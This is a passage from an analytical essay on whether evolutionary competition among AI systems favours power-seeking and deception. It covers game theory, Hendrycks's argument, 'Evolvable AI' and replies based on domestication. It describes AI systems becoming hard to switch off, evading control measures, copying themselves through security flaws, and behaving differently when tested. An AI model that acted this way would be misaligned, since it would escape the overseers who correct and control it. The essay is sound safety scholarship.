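# When Equilibrium Reasoning About Competing AI Agents Misleads Safety Arguments

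## Selection, equilibrium and the form of the argument

Evolutionary arguments in AI safety concern populations of AI systems rather than individual systems. Developers, companies and users run many systems, keep some, drop others, and build new ones from those they keep. If this process favours a trait, the trait should become common whether or not anyone wanted it. The worry is mostly about power-seeking and deception. Power-seeking means acquiring more resources, influence or freedom from control than the assigned task requires. Deception means behaviour that benefits the system by producing false beliefs in others, regardless of the system's internal processes. Critics reply that humans control which systems spread, or that the path a population takes matters more than the equilibrium it would eventually reach.

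The argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems differ from one another.
2. Later systems inherit traits from earlier ones.
3. Some systems leave more copies, or stay in use longer, than others.
4. Power-seeking or deception raises the rate at which a system leaves copies or stays in use.
5. So in the long run, power-seeking or deceptive systems prevail.
6. So safety work should assume such systems and prepare for them.

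Lines 1 to 4 are claims about the world that evidence could in principle confirm or refute. The first three are fairly easy to grant, so most of the factual dispute is about line 4. Line 5 is a claim about dynamics, namely where a population with those properties ends up, and someone could accept all four premises and still reject it. Line 6 is advice for the present based on that prediction. A *limit argument* has this form, reasoning from what selection would produce in the long run to what safety work should expect or prepare for.

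### What selection requires

Selection is a change in a population's make-up that happens because some types leave more copies, or last longer, than others. A type's *fitness* is its rate of copying and survival, whoever or whatever does the copying. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gives the usual conditions for selection: individuals vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness passes from parent to offspring. The third condition is slightly too strict, because only the trait has to be inherited. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that if tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer makes any difference to fitness.

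These conditions do not require genes. Lewontin noted that cultural inheritance would also satisfy them, and that the types need not compete for anything scarce. For example, two bacterial strains growing in surplus broth undergo selection if one divides faster. He also described experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues on bare RNA molecules copying themselves in a test tube. With a chemical that inhibits copying, the ordinary molecule doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0, so the ratio of mutant to ordinary molecules would grow about 40,000-fold in an hour. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every 1.0 minute and the mutant had no advantage. A type's fitness depends on its environment, so line 4 is incomplete until someone specifies the environment in which deception is an advantage.

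Godfrey-Smith's analysis gives little support to the objection that reasoning about selection doesn't apply to AI systems because people design them on purpose. He sees no theoretical divide within biology between natural and artificial selection, and selection can act on variation that somebody directed, as it does when a developer picks the better of two models.

Even when all three conditions (variation, heredity and differing success) hold, a population may not change. Godfrey-Smith takes a counterexample from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which twelve individuals are split evenly among three levels of wealth. Two of the four richest leave two offspring each, two of the four poorest leave none, and everyone else leaves one. Wealth is strongly heritable, yet the next generation has the same mix of wealth as the last, because offspring tend to be a little poorer than their parents,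 which cancels the reproductive advantage of the rich.

### Games and payoffs

How well a trait does often depends on what everyone else is doing. Deception, for example, may work well among trusting partners and badly among suspicious ones. Game theory models such an interaction as a *game*, with a set of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff for every combination of strategies. In evolutionary game theory, the payoff represents fitness.

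The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two agents working for different firms each choose whether to honour a deal (cooperate) or break it (defect). The table shows what the first agent earns.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns an agent 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defection is better either way, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

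That is the game played once. Now let the same two agents meet again with probability $w$ after every round. A player using *Always Defect* does just that. A player using *Tit-for-Tat* cooperates in the first round and afterwards repeats whatever the other player did last. With $w = 0.9$ a pairing lasts ten rounds on average, and the expected totals are:

| | Against Tit-for-Tat | Against Always Defect |
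|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-Tat** | 30 | 9 |
| **Always Defect** | 14 | 10 |

A defector who meets Tit-for-Tat collects 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the nine remaining rounds, for a total of 14. Two Tit-for-Tat players each collect 3 in every round, for a total of 30. So the best reply to Tit-for-Tat is now Tit-for-Tat, while the best reply to Always Defect is still Always Defect. With these payoffs, the change happens once $w$ exceeds one half.

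Axelrod and Hamilton (1981), in *The evolution of cooperation*, built their theory of reciprocity on this game. They showed that reciprocal cooperation can get started among defectors and can resist invasion once established, but that a population of unconditional defectors can also resist invasion at any value of $w$. They also found that if the players know in advance how many rounds there will be, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, hence none in the round before it, and so on back to the first. The same exploitative trait can therefore be the only stable outcome or one of two, depending on whether the parties expect to meet again.

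### Nash equilibrium and evolutionary stability

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma has exactly one, mutual defection. If the game is repeated and players can choose only Tit-for-Tat or Always Defect, everyone playing Tit-for-Tat is a Nash equilibrium, and so is everyone playing Always Defect.

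For populations this notion is a little weak, because it allows a newcomer who does *equally* well to creep in. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced a stricter one in 1973, the *evolutionarily stable strategy* or ESS: a strategy that, once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can invade. Write $\pi(x, y)$ for the payoff to a player using $x$ against a player using $y$. In the form that Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, use, $x$ is an ESS if two conditions hold for every other strategy $y$:

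$$\text{(a)}\quad \pi(y, x) \le \pi(x, x)$$

$$\text{(b)}\quad \text{if } \pi(y, x) = \pi(x, x), \text{ then } \pi(y, y) < \pi(x, y)$$

Condition (a) is the Nash condition, which requires that the invader do no better against the residents than the residents do against each other. If they do equally well, condition (b) requires that the invader do worse against other invaders than the residents do.

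Tit-for-Tat shows why the second condition matters. It is an ESS when the only rival is Always Defect, because Tit-for-Tat scores 30 against itself and Always Defect scores only 14 against it. If Always Cooperate is added, the two cooperative strategies score 30 against themselves and each other. Condition (a) then holds with a tie and condition (b) fails, so unconditional cooperators can spread by drift without selection opposing them. Once they are common, defectors can invade. Whether a strategy is an ESS therefore depends on which alternatives the modeller allowed, and a model of AI competition can go wrong in the same way if it omits a strategy that some developer later builds.

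An ESS also resists only rare invaders. Hofbauer and Sigmund describe an invasion barrier, a share of the population above which newcomers may succeed. A firm that deploys a million copies of a new agent in a week could exceed that barrier.

### From payoffs to change over time

Both definitions so far are static. They pick out certain states without describing any process that leads there. The standard model of the process is the *replicator dynamics*, which Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, introduced. Let $x_i$ be the share of the population using strategy $i$. Then

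$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar{f}), \qquad f_i = \sum_j a_{ij}x_j, \qquad \bar{f} = \sum_i x_i f_i$$

The left side is the rate at which the share of strategy $i$ changes. On the right, $f_i$ is the average payoff to a user of strategy $i$ when it meets others at random, $a_{ij}$ is its payoff against strategy $j$, and $\bar{f}$ is the average payoff over the whole population. A strategy's share grows when its payoff is above the population average and shrinks when it is below. The factor $x_i$ is there because strategies spread by being copied, so a common strategy produces more copies than a rare one, and a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero.

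Taylor and Jonker had two mechanisms in mind, offspring who act like their parents and individuals who switch to whatever is doing well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes a later result about the second. Schlag proved in 1998 that the replicator dynamics follow if each player looks at one other player at random and, if that player earned more, adopts their strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Firms that imitate their more profitable rivals follow this rule at least roughly.

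In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, let $x$ be the share of cooperators. They earn $3x$ on average, defectors earn $1 + 4x$, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x(1-x)(1+x)$$

This is negative for every mixed population, so cooperators decline from any starting mix, and the average payoff falls from 3 towards 1. Selection here favours the type with the higher payoff, even though the spread of that type lowers everyone's payoff.

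An equilibrium in this setting is a point where change stops, but it need not be stable. A population of only cooperators is at equilibrium because there are no defectors to copy, yet a single defector is enough to start the decline. Taylor and Jonker observed that an equilibrium persists if nothing disturbs it, that in real life something almost surely will, and that the interesting equilibria are those to which the population returns. Every Nash equilibrium is a resting point of the replicator dynamics, as Hofbauer and Sigmund explain, but some resting points are not Nash equilibria, and some Nash equilibria do not attract nearby populations.

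Finding an equilibrium also doesn't show how quickly a population approaches it. With the payoffs above, defectors go from 1% to 99% of the population in about 6.55 units of time. Dividing every payoff by 100 leaves the equilibrium and the direction of change the same, but the rise then takes about 655 units. The payoff table doesn't specify whether a unit is a week or a decade, so that has to be established empirically.

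The starting point can also matter. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) warned that a game may have more than one ESS, in which case the initial mix decides which one the population reaches. The repeated game above is an example. Some populations never settle at all, and Maynard Smith reported a simulated one that kept cycling. Hofbauer and Sigmund give the more general result that every reasonable process of adaptation fails to lead to a Nash equilibrium in some games.

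Line 5 still holds in at least one case. Akin proved in 1980 that if every strategy is present at the start, the replicator dynamics eliminates in the limit any strategy that is *strictly dominated*, meaning that some other strategy earns more whatever the opponent does. If restraint is to power-seeking what cooperation is to defection in the one-shot game, restraint dies out. But this needs a much stronger version of line 4 than people usually defend. Power-seeking would have to earn more than restraint against every possible mix of other systems, not just the mix in today's market, and that includes a population full of power-seekers. The payoffs would also have to stay fixed for as long as the process takes, in a large population whose members meet at random.

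### Four processes that go by the name of evolution

People who say that AI systems evolve may mean quite different things, and the premises do not fare equally well under each of them.

| Process | What varies | How traits carry over | What determines success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient training | A network's weights, from step to step | Each step starts from the previous weights | The error or reward measure that developers chose |
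| Developers choosing among models | Candidate models and training recipes | The next model reuses data, code or weights | Test results, cost, safety checks |
| Customers choosing among products | Products on sale | Vendors keep and imitate what sells | Price, usefulness, apparent usefulness |
| Agents copying prompts or agents | Instructions, stored notes, whole agents | Agents reuse text or launch copies | Whatever leads an agent to pass something on |

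Gradient training fits Lewontin's conditions worst. It adjusts one network in small steps that each aim to reduce error on the training data, so there is no population of competing networks copied at different rates. Reinforcement learning comes somewhat closer, because it samples several attempts and strengthens the tendencies behind the successful ones, but the competition is then between behaviours inside a single model. "Selection" is therefore a loose analogy at this level, although it is literal at the other three.

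Evidence about one selection process does not automatically apply to another. A training run might reward a model for flattering the people who rate its answers, and the developer might then discard that model because it flatters, even though customers might have loved it. Lewontin described a direct parallel in the mould *Aspergillus*, where a defective particle inside the cell suppresses the normal version and so spreads within its host. Moulds that carry only the defective particle die, so selection among moulds opposes the defect that selection among particles favours, and the result is a lasting mixture of normal and defective particles. An instruction would be in a similar position if agents readily passed it to one another but it led customers to cancel the service.

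The processes can also operate together. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a future in which AI systems design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. Humans therefore set the fitness of every available design, but they no longer write the designs.

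## The case that competition ends in power-seeking and deceptive AI

In the best-known version of the evolutionary argument, competition erodes even the control that humans keep in Harris's model. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues from the premises that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are right, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. Careful developers can't prevent this on their own by building altruistic systems, because other developers will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

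Hendrycks calls a system selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information, often at the expense of others. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass so that a grazing animal will eat it, is selfish in this sense even though it intends nothing. This category is much wider than power-seeking and deception. Hendrycks includes many cases in which a system takes over a task and leaves a person jobless. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, adds systems that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors. So evidence that selection favours selfish systems in this wide sense would not by itself show that it favours deceptive ones.

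### Why firms and militaries would hand over control

In Hendrycks's scenario, humans give up control through a series of individually reasonable decisions. A firm starts by having people check everything its AI agent produces. After months with nothing to correct, it drops the checks to save money. After the agent has spent a year writing successful advertisements to detailed instructions, managers find they can simply ask for a new campaign. The agent can carry out such open-ended requests better with a bank account, authority over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire, so the firm grants those too. A rival that keeps people involved at each step pays more and moves more slowly. Hendrycks expects the same of states, which will want AI systems for defence and can't risk falling behind each other.

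If each firm does better by delegating whether or not its rivals do, the firms face a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and all end up with less oversight than they would have chosen together. But a firm whose unsupervised agent makes serious mistakes may lose to a more cautious competitor, so the scenario requires such mistakes to be rare, slow to surface, or harmful mainly to people outside the firm.

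Hendrycks's evidence that competition already works this way comes from the history of the field. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, used explicit rules that its designers could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and was stronger and more general, but nobody could work out its strategy by reading the code. Large language models then developed abilities that their developers hadn't anticipated. At each step, developers gave up some understanding in exchange for performance. This is decent evidence that competition can remove a safety property that nobody wanted to lose. It is weaker evidence about deception, because the better methods were more opaque but may or may not be more deceptive.

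### Why selfish systems would spread

Hendrycks thinks AI development easily meets Lewontin's conditions. Users adapt agents to different tasks, which supplies variation. Even a model trained from scratch inherits a lot from earlier models, because developers reuse architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Systems also differ in fitness, since some are adopted more widely than others. It is harder to show that selfish traits raise fitness, and his several arguments for this vary in strength.

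One argument is that competition favors agents with fewer constraints. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when it expects not to be caught. It may rarely do so, but it comes out ahead whenever an undetected breach would be profitable. However, customers, insurers and business partners may prefer an agent they know to be bound by the law, in which case the constraint is profitable. The argument is therefore strongest where outsiders can't tell the two agents apart. There, the most profitable agent is one that lacks the constraint but appears to have it.

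An AI system spreads if it is useful or merely seems useful. Human raters reward answers they believe are true, so when a model knows more than its raters, training can reward it for agreeing with their mistakes. This pressure towards deception comes from the limits of the people who select the systems, and it can arise without anyone having bad intentions.

His argument about self-preservation seems the strongest because it assumes little. If one AI system is easy to switch off and another is so embedded in daily operations that switching it off would be a serious nuisance, the second is more likely to still be running a few years later. This is true even if neither system wants to survive. His argument about power-seeking is similar but weaker. A system with more resources and influence is better at achieving its creator's goals, so more people adopt it. That holds only as long as the creator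 benefits from the extra influence or fails to notice it.

These traits would also reinforce each other. A system that persuades its overseers to delegate more weakens the human selection that might have removed it. Hendrycks expects the process to be fast because the amount of change depends on the number of generations, and he imagines AI generations lasting minutes, with millions or billions of them in a human lifetime. But those numbers apply only once AI systems produce their successors without waiting for people to train, test and approve them.

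### Why cooperation might not extend to humans

Natural selection has also produced altruistic animals, such as vampire bats that share blood with hungry neighbours and worker ants that never reproduce. Hendrycks therefore asks whether each of the main explanations of altruism gives reason to expect altruism toward humans from advanced AIs.

Reciprocity requires that both sides have something to offer. Suppose an AI system pays a cost $c$ in each round to help a person, who gives back a benefit $b$ for as long as the help continues, and that another round follows with probability $w$. If the person plays Tit-for-Tat, helping throughout is worth $(b-c)/(1-w)$ to the system, while taking the first benefit and never helping is worth $b$. Helping is better when

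$$wb > c$$

With $w = 0.9$ and $c = 1$, the person's help must be worth more than about 1.11 for helping them to be worthwhile. If it is worth less than $c$, no amount of repetition is enough. Hendrycks expects this to happen once AI systems are far more capable than people, and compares it to how rarely humans cooperate with ravens. But people could offer things besides skill, such as electricity, legal permission and leaving the system switched on, so reciprocity would fail only after humans had lost control of those too.

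Kin selection favours helping relatives when $rb > c$, where $r$ measures how closely the two are related and $b$ is now the benefit to the relative. However we define relatedness for AI systems, they would share far more with each other than with us, and for exact copies $r$ is close to 1. So kin selection would, if anything, make AI systems loyal to one another. Under group selection, groups that include humans would lose to groups made up only of AI systems unless the humans contributed something. Selection between groups also tends to go with hostility towards outsiders. Hendrycks gives the example of chimpanzees, which cooperate within their own troop but are vicious towards others.

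Another hope is that sufficiently intelligent systems will discover morality and act on it. Hendrycks replies that this hope requires three separate assumptions: reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and systems that know them will act on them. A utilitarian AI system might conclude, for instance, that replacing people with digital minds would produce more pleasure from the same energy.

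He is more hopeful about incentives, artificial consciences and institutions, and he grants that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition and so thwart natural selection. His conclusion therefore holds only if such coordination doesn't happen, a condition that the paper's title rather obscures.

### Evolvable AI

Three years later, the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels made a more careful version of this case in *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026). They discuss AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can evolve, and they distinguish two scenarios. In the *breeder* scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In the *ecosystem* scenario, success depends on an open environment, and human control erodes. They don't claim that today's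 systems have already reached the ecosystem scenario.

Müller and colleagues base their prediction for the ecosystem scenario partly on decades of experiments with digital evolution. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes one such system, Tierra, in a critical discussion of their paper. In Tierra, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and no human decides which ones do well. Some programs evolved into parasites, which had lost their own copying code and used a neighbour's. Hyperparasites, which exploited the parasites, evolved later. Müller and colleagues conclude that selfish replication reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

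These experiments are good evidence that exploitation doesn't require intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, makes the same point with the rabies virus, which manipulates its mammalian hosts without any intelligence. The danger could therefore arrive well before AI matches human ability in every area. But a program in Tierra only has to copy itself to persist, whereas a commercial agent spreads because someone pays for it. The experiments are therefore evidence about AI systems that already copy themselves in the open, but they don't show whether AI development will produce such systems.

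Müller and colleagues think the breeder scenario can turn into the ecosystem one. Farmers have bred cattle for milk and maize for size, and neither trait makes the organism harder to control. Developers breed AI systems for cognitive ability, which narrows the gap in ability that lets humans control them. Different people also select AI systems in several rounds. A company may choose the most docile model, but platforms then favour whatever holds attention, and criminals favour whatever helps them attack. If a model is openly downloadable, anyone can copy and modify it.

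A further argument is that imperfect control selects for escape, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a hypothetical control measure deletes 99% of ordinary programs in each round, but only 50% of the copies of a variant that can partly evade it. Survival rates are then 1% and 50%, so the ratio of evaders to ordinary programs rises 50-fold per round. A variant that starts out as one program in a million is in the majority after four rounds. If the measure deletes only 90% of ordinary programs, the ratio rises 5-fold per round and the variant needs nine rounds to reach a majority. Stricter control therefore selects more strongly for evasion, as long as some evaders survive.

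This is why the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research calls for human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". But the example also suggests that imperfect control could be enough. Stricter control leaves fewer programs in which an evading variant could arise, so the population may die out before one appears. Imperfect vaccination eradicated smallpox, although Boudry notes that such success is rare. Whether 99% control is dangerous or sufficient depends on how easily evasion arises, which we can't estimate for AI from the biological analogy.

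An old experiment shows that evasion can also arise under a breeder. As Muehlhauser recounts, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his digital organisms replicated, so he tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying until it was over. Ofria chose the criterion and controlled reproduction throughout, but he was selecting for slow copying during the test, which the organisms could most easily achieve by behaving differently when tested.

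AI evolution could also be much faster than biological evolution. Developers can copy what one model has learned into the next, whereas animals don't pass on learned skills through their genes. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls this Lamarckian evolution, after the theory that offspring inherit traits their parents acquired during life. New variants can also come from deliberate design rather than chance mutation. And developers can move a working module from one line of systems into an unrelated one, which in nature is routine mainly among microbes. All three speed up the spread of whatever traits selection favours, including safety if the people in charge select for it.

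Critics have concentrated on that last condition. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, dispute that natural selection will give AI systems the drives of evolved creatures. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeder and ecosystem but want measurable thresholds to tell which one a deployment resembles.

### A future that almost nobody chose

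The same reasoning applies to competition in general. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The definition excludes competition that someone set up for a purpose, such as a regulated market, and it doesn't require the outcome to be bad.

Assadi's historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but an acre of farmland fed more people than an acre of forest. When the two groups fought over land, the farmers usually outnumbered the hunter-gatherers. Over thousands of years hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, and at no point could humanity have decided against farming.

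The future cases are more speculative. Robin Hanson's 1998 paper on interstellar colonisation concerns a race into space, in which settlers who put all their resources into reaching the next star spread faster than those who stop to use what they have found. Over time the frontier, and perhaps eventually everything, belongs to those who care mostly about spreading. In a second case, digital minds copy and modify themselves to do their jobs better, and might gradually lose whatever doesn't help them compete. Assadi's sources for this case include Nick Bostrom's 2004 essay on the future of human evolution. Bostrom later described an extreme version in which the minds also lose conscious experience.

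Assadi identifies three things that could block such a future. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Strong coordination between states or other actors could do the same without a central authority. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that groups could ignore their competitors and live as they liked, as the Andaman Islanders did before ships could reach them. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability has a lower bound:

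$$P(\text{evolutionary future}) \ge P(\text{no } W)\cdot P(\text{no } C \mid \text{no } W)\cdot P(\text{no } D \mid \text{no } W, \text{no } C)$$

Here $W$ is world government, $C$ is strong coordination and $D$ is a strong defensive advantage. Someone who assigns each block a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones have failed, gets a bound of 12.5%, or 0.8% if each chance is 80%. Both bounds leave out the chance that humanity dies out, or loses power to uncontrolled AI, before any of this happens.

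This calculation depends heavily on the assumption of inevitability, which the present seems to contradict. There is no world government today, yet countries maintain practices that put them at a disadvantage. Assadi mentions that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer. Constitutions and religions have also preserved fairly arbitrary choices for centuries.

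He thinks this slack is temporary for two reasons. First, it depends on average wealth being far above subsistence, which lets societies survive some inefficiency. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, economic growth must eventually stop, and population growth could then bring people back to the edge of subsistence. Second, technology now changes too quickly for selection to finish. Before the best practice for one level of technology has spread everywhere, the next level makes a different practice best. If technology eventually stops changing, the best practice will have time to spread.

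The second reason complicates Hendrycks's expectation that rapid AI development will speed up selection. More generations per year give selection more opportunities to act, but rapid development also changes which traits are advantageous, and a trait takes over only if it stays advantageous for enough generations. Persuading human raters, for example, might help a system until developers replace the raters with automated tests. Traits such as being hard to switch off are more likely to take over, since they would probably help under most technologies.

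Assadi treats AI as a possible way to prevent an evolutionary future, as well as a threat. AI systems that don't age, and that can detect and undo changes in their own goals, might let a civilisation lock in values chosen by some group of humans. That would prevent an evolutionary future, whatever one thinks of the group.

### Whether competition selects for bad values

So far the argument has been about which behaviour wins. Concluding that the winners will also have bad values takes a further step, to which there is a well-known objection. An agent with good long-term goals can see that losing the competition would defeat those goals, so it competes as hard as anyone else and turns to what it cares about once it is safe. Assadi traces this objection to Carl Shulman in 2012 and to Paul Christiano's elaboration the following year. Christiano's 2019 essay on the "strategy-stealing assumption"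 gave the objection its usual name.

In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) compares an agent that wants to create happiness with one that wants to make paperclips. Both need resources first and can gather them in exactly the same way, so they differ only in what they eventually do with them. In the replicator dynamics, two types with equal fitness keep the same ratio to each other forever, so if agents with good values start with half the resources and can copy every successful strategy, they also end with half.

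Carlsmith thinks that human labour will be hopelessly uncompetitive in the long run, but competitive AI systems could in principle work for human values, just as a parent who can't fight can hire a security guard. This requires someone to have solved the technical problem of pointing AI systems at those values at little extra cost.

The objection is less reassuring about power-seeking and deception, because both are kinds of behaviour. If gathering resources and misleading rivals is the winning strategy, a good agent that copies it will do the same. If the objection is right, this behaviour still spreads but doesn't reveal what the agents ultimately want, so people overseeing AI systems couldn't use it to tell good agents from bad ones during the competition.

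Carlsmith's own reply begins by separating two problems that people often confuse. Coordination could in principle solve the first, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that it will. In an arms race, for example, every party would prefer that all of them spent less, so they all have a reason to agree on limits. The wasteful version of Hanson's colonisation race is similar. The second problem is harder because good values are at a disadvantage that no agreement would remove.

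His main example is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose burning an entire galaxy gets you to the next one 1% faster. The paperclip maker would rather keep the galaxy, so it would willingly agree with everyone else not to burn it. The locust has no reason to agree, because it wants to burn the galaxy. Anyone who wants to use the galaxy for something else must either give up that use or fall behind.

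Good agents could also have more ordinary handicaps. They might refuse to lie or steal. Hendrycks makes the same point about constraints in another setting. The most competitive strategy might involve suffering that only good agents object to. They may have fragile biological humans to protect, or spend effort making sure their successors share their values. Some values might be harder to persuade people of. Agents that stop to reflect can also lose to agents that don't, even when the hasty agents are making mistakes by their own standards.

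This is a good reason to doubt that strategy-stealing works perfectly, but it doesn't show that locusts win. Carlsmith admits that he gets to pick the rival, and that it would be surprising if no conceivable value system had an advantage over good values. The real competition may never produce the rival that beats them. He does see some pressure toward such a rival, since agents that come to value power for its own sake may gain an edge over agents that value it as a means. But he also doubts that there is a single scale of competitiveness, because A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. The outcome also depends heavily on physics. One commenter on the talk put the chance that space warfare favours the defender at about 80%, in which case a locust that arrives second gets very little.

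### Which claims concern the limit

These arguments apply at very different times, and quoting them together makes the case look more immediate than most of its proponents intend.

| Claim | Source | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Firms delegate more to AI systems and check less | Hendrycks | The next few years |
| Selecting for cognitive ability weakens human control | Müller and colleagues | The next few years, before AI reaches human level |
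| Selection in the open favours parasites and deceivers | Müller and colleagues | Once AI systems copy themselves outside human control, perhaps soon |
| AI systems gain nothing by cooperating with humans | Hendrycks | Once AI far exceeds human ability and humans control little that it needs |
| Competition uses up today's slack | Assadi | After growth and technological change slow down |
| Agents that value only expansion outcompete the rest | Hanson, Carlsmith | The limit |

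Carlsmith says that he is discussing the very long term and that the next hundred years are "up for grabs". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), by contrast, want immediate regulation. In *Reply to Boudry*, they point to AI systems that have already copied themselves to other machines by exploiting security flaws, though they acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability.

Hendrycks's account of delegation describes what firms could do this year, but his prediction that selfish systems will dominate requires many rounds of selection. Suppose honest systems are 1% less fit than deceptive ones in each round, and that the two start out equally common. After 20 rounds, honest systems still make up 45% of the population. After 1,000 rounds, there is one honest system for about every 23,000 deceptive ones. If companies replace their models every four months, 20 rounds take almost seven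 years, which gives people time to notice the trend and change what they reward. If AI systems revise themselves every hour without supervision, 1,000 rounds take six weeks.

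## The case that whoever controls copying decides what wins

The main reply to Hendrycks, from the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, starts from the point that people who can notice a trend and change what they reward are in the position of breeders. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for selection, but they deny that we can infer from this which traits will spread. Dogs also meet those conditions, and breeders have made many of them meek.

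Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks's argument changes the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through. His premises use Lewontin's minimal sense, which applies whether or not anyone is choosing, but his expectation of selfishness comes from wild animals, where nobody is. Hendrycks sets this difference aside in an appendix, saying it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that selection can occur either way, but they think the presence of a chooser determines what it produces. They therefore dispute the premise that power-seeking or deception raises fitness.

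### Darwinian spaces

Their framework comes from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. He places each evolving population in a space whose dimensions describe how closely it resembles textbook cases. These dimensions include how accurately parents pass on their traits, whether small changes in design make small differences to success, and whether success depends on an individual's own features or on luck. Populations can be marginal in different ways. Slime moulds lack a clear division between reproductive cells and the rest of the body, and most computer viruses multiply without varying.

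Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is far from the textbook cases on several dimensions:

| Dimension | Typical wild animals | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Rare copying errors and recombination | Unclear, but designers make many changes on purpose |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From any design that a developer can read, buy or imitate |
| Size of steps | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
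| Who selects | Nobody | People with some foresight |

Only the last row gives much reason to expect docile systems. Free borrowing between lineages blurs the lines of descent, which Boudry and Friederich say weakens natural selection, but it can also spread a harmful trait quickly if that trait sells. They consider foresight the most important dimension, and they think it matters more in choosing among variants than in producing them. For example, a breeder who picks the tamest puppy from each litter will get tame dogs even if the mutations are random.

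### What domestication predicts

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, because most of them choose their own mates. According to Boudry and Friederich, AI systems qualify fully. GPT-5 exists because people decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 competed with other language models in the wild and left slightly altered copies of itself.

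In the wild, organisms that stay alive and gather resources leave more surviving offspring in almost any environment, so selfishness evolves repeatedly. But a dog that attacks people is likely to be put down or kept from breeding, so aggression lowers its fitness. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to treat visibly deceptive or power-hungry AI systems in much the same way. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) extends the argument to current chatbots, which developers select for usefulness and therefore, if anything, for submissiveness and flattery. It emphasises the danger that such a chatbot will agree with a user's delusions.

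Boudry and Friederich point out that domestication doesn't guarantee safety, so their prediction depends on what the breeders want. Some breeders wanted vicious dogs and got them, and an army that selected AI systems for lethality would get systems that were both domesticated and lethal.

It also depends on the breeders staying in control. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money, Boudry and Friederich would expect them to become selfish and resist being switched off, much as Hendrycks says. They accept that this could pose a grave danger to human societies, and that human error or a malicious actor could cause it. Such escapes are familiar in biology. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of research on feral animals and plants, describes domestication as not always one-way, even though it can leave organisms poorly suited to life in the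 wild.

Boudry and Friederich add that an AI system that escaped human control might direct its own evolution, so selection still wouldn't be blind. This is a fair point about natural selection, but it offers little reassurance, because the system's own preferences would then determine what its successors were like, and those preferences might be bad for reasons unrelated to evolution.

### Breeders who compete with each other

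One objection is that developers, like breeders, need to make money. A developer may control every copy of its model and still feel forced to release whatever sells.

Boudry and Friederich respond with the history of two other dangerous technologies, aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and regulators require it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear safety standards rose, although critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode them, and nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy.

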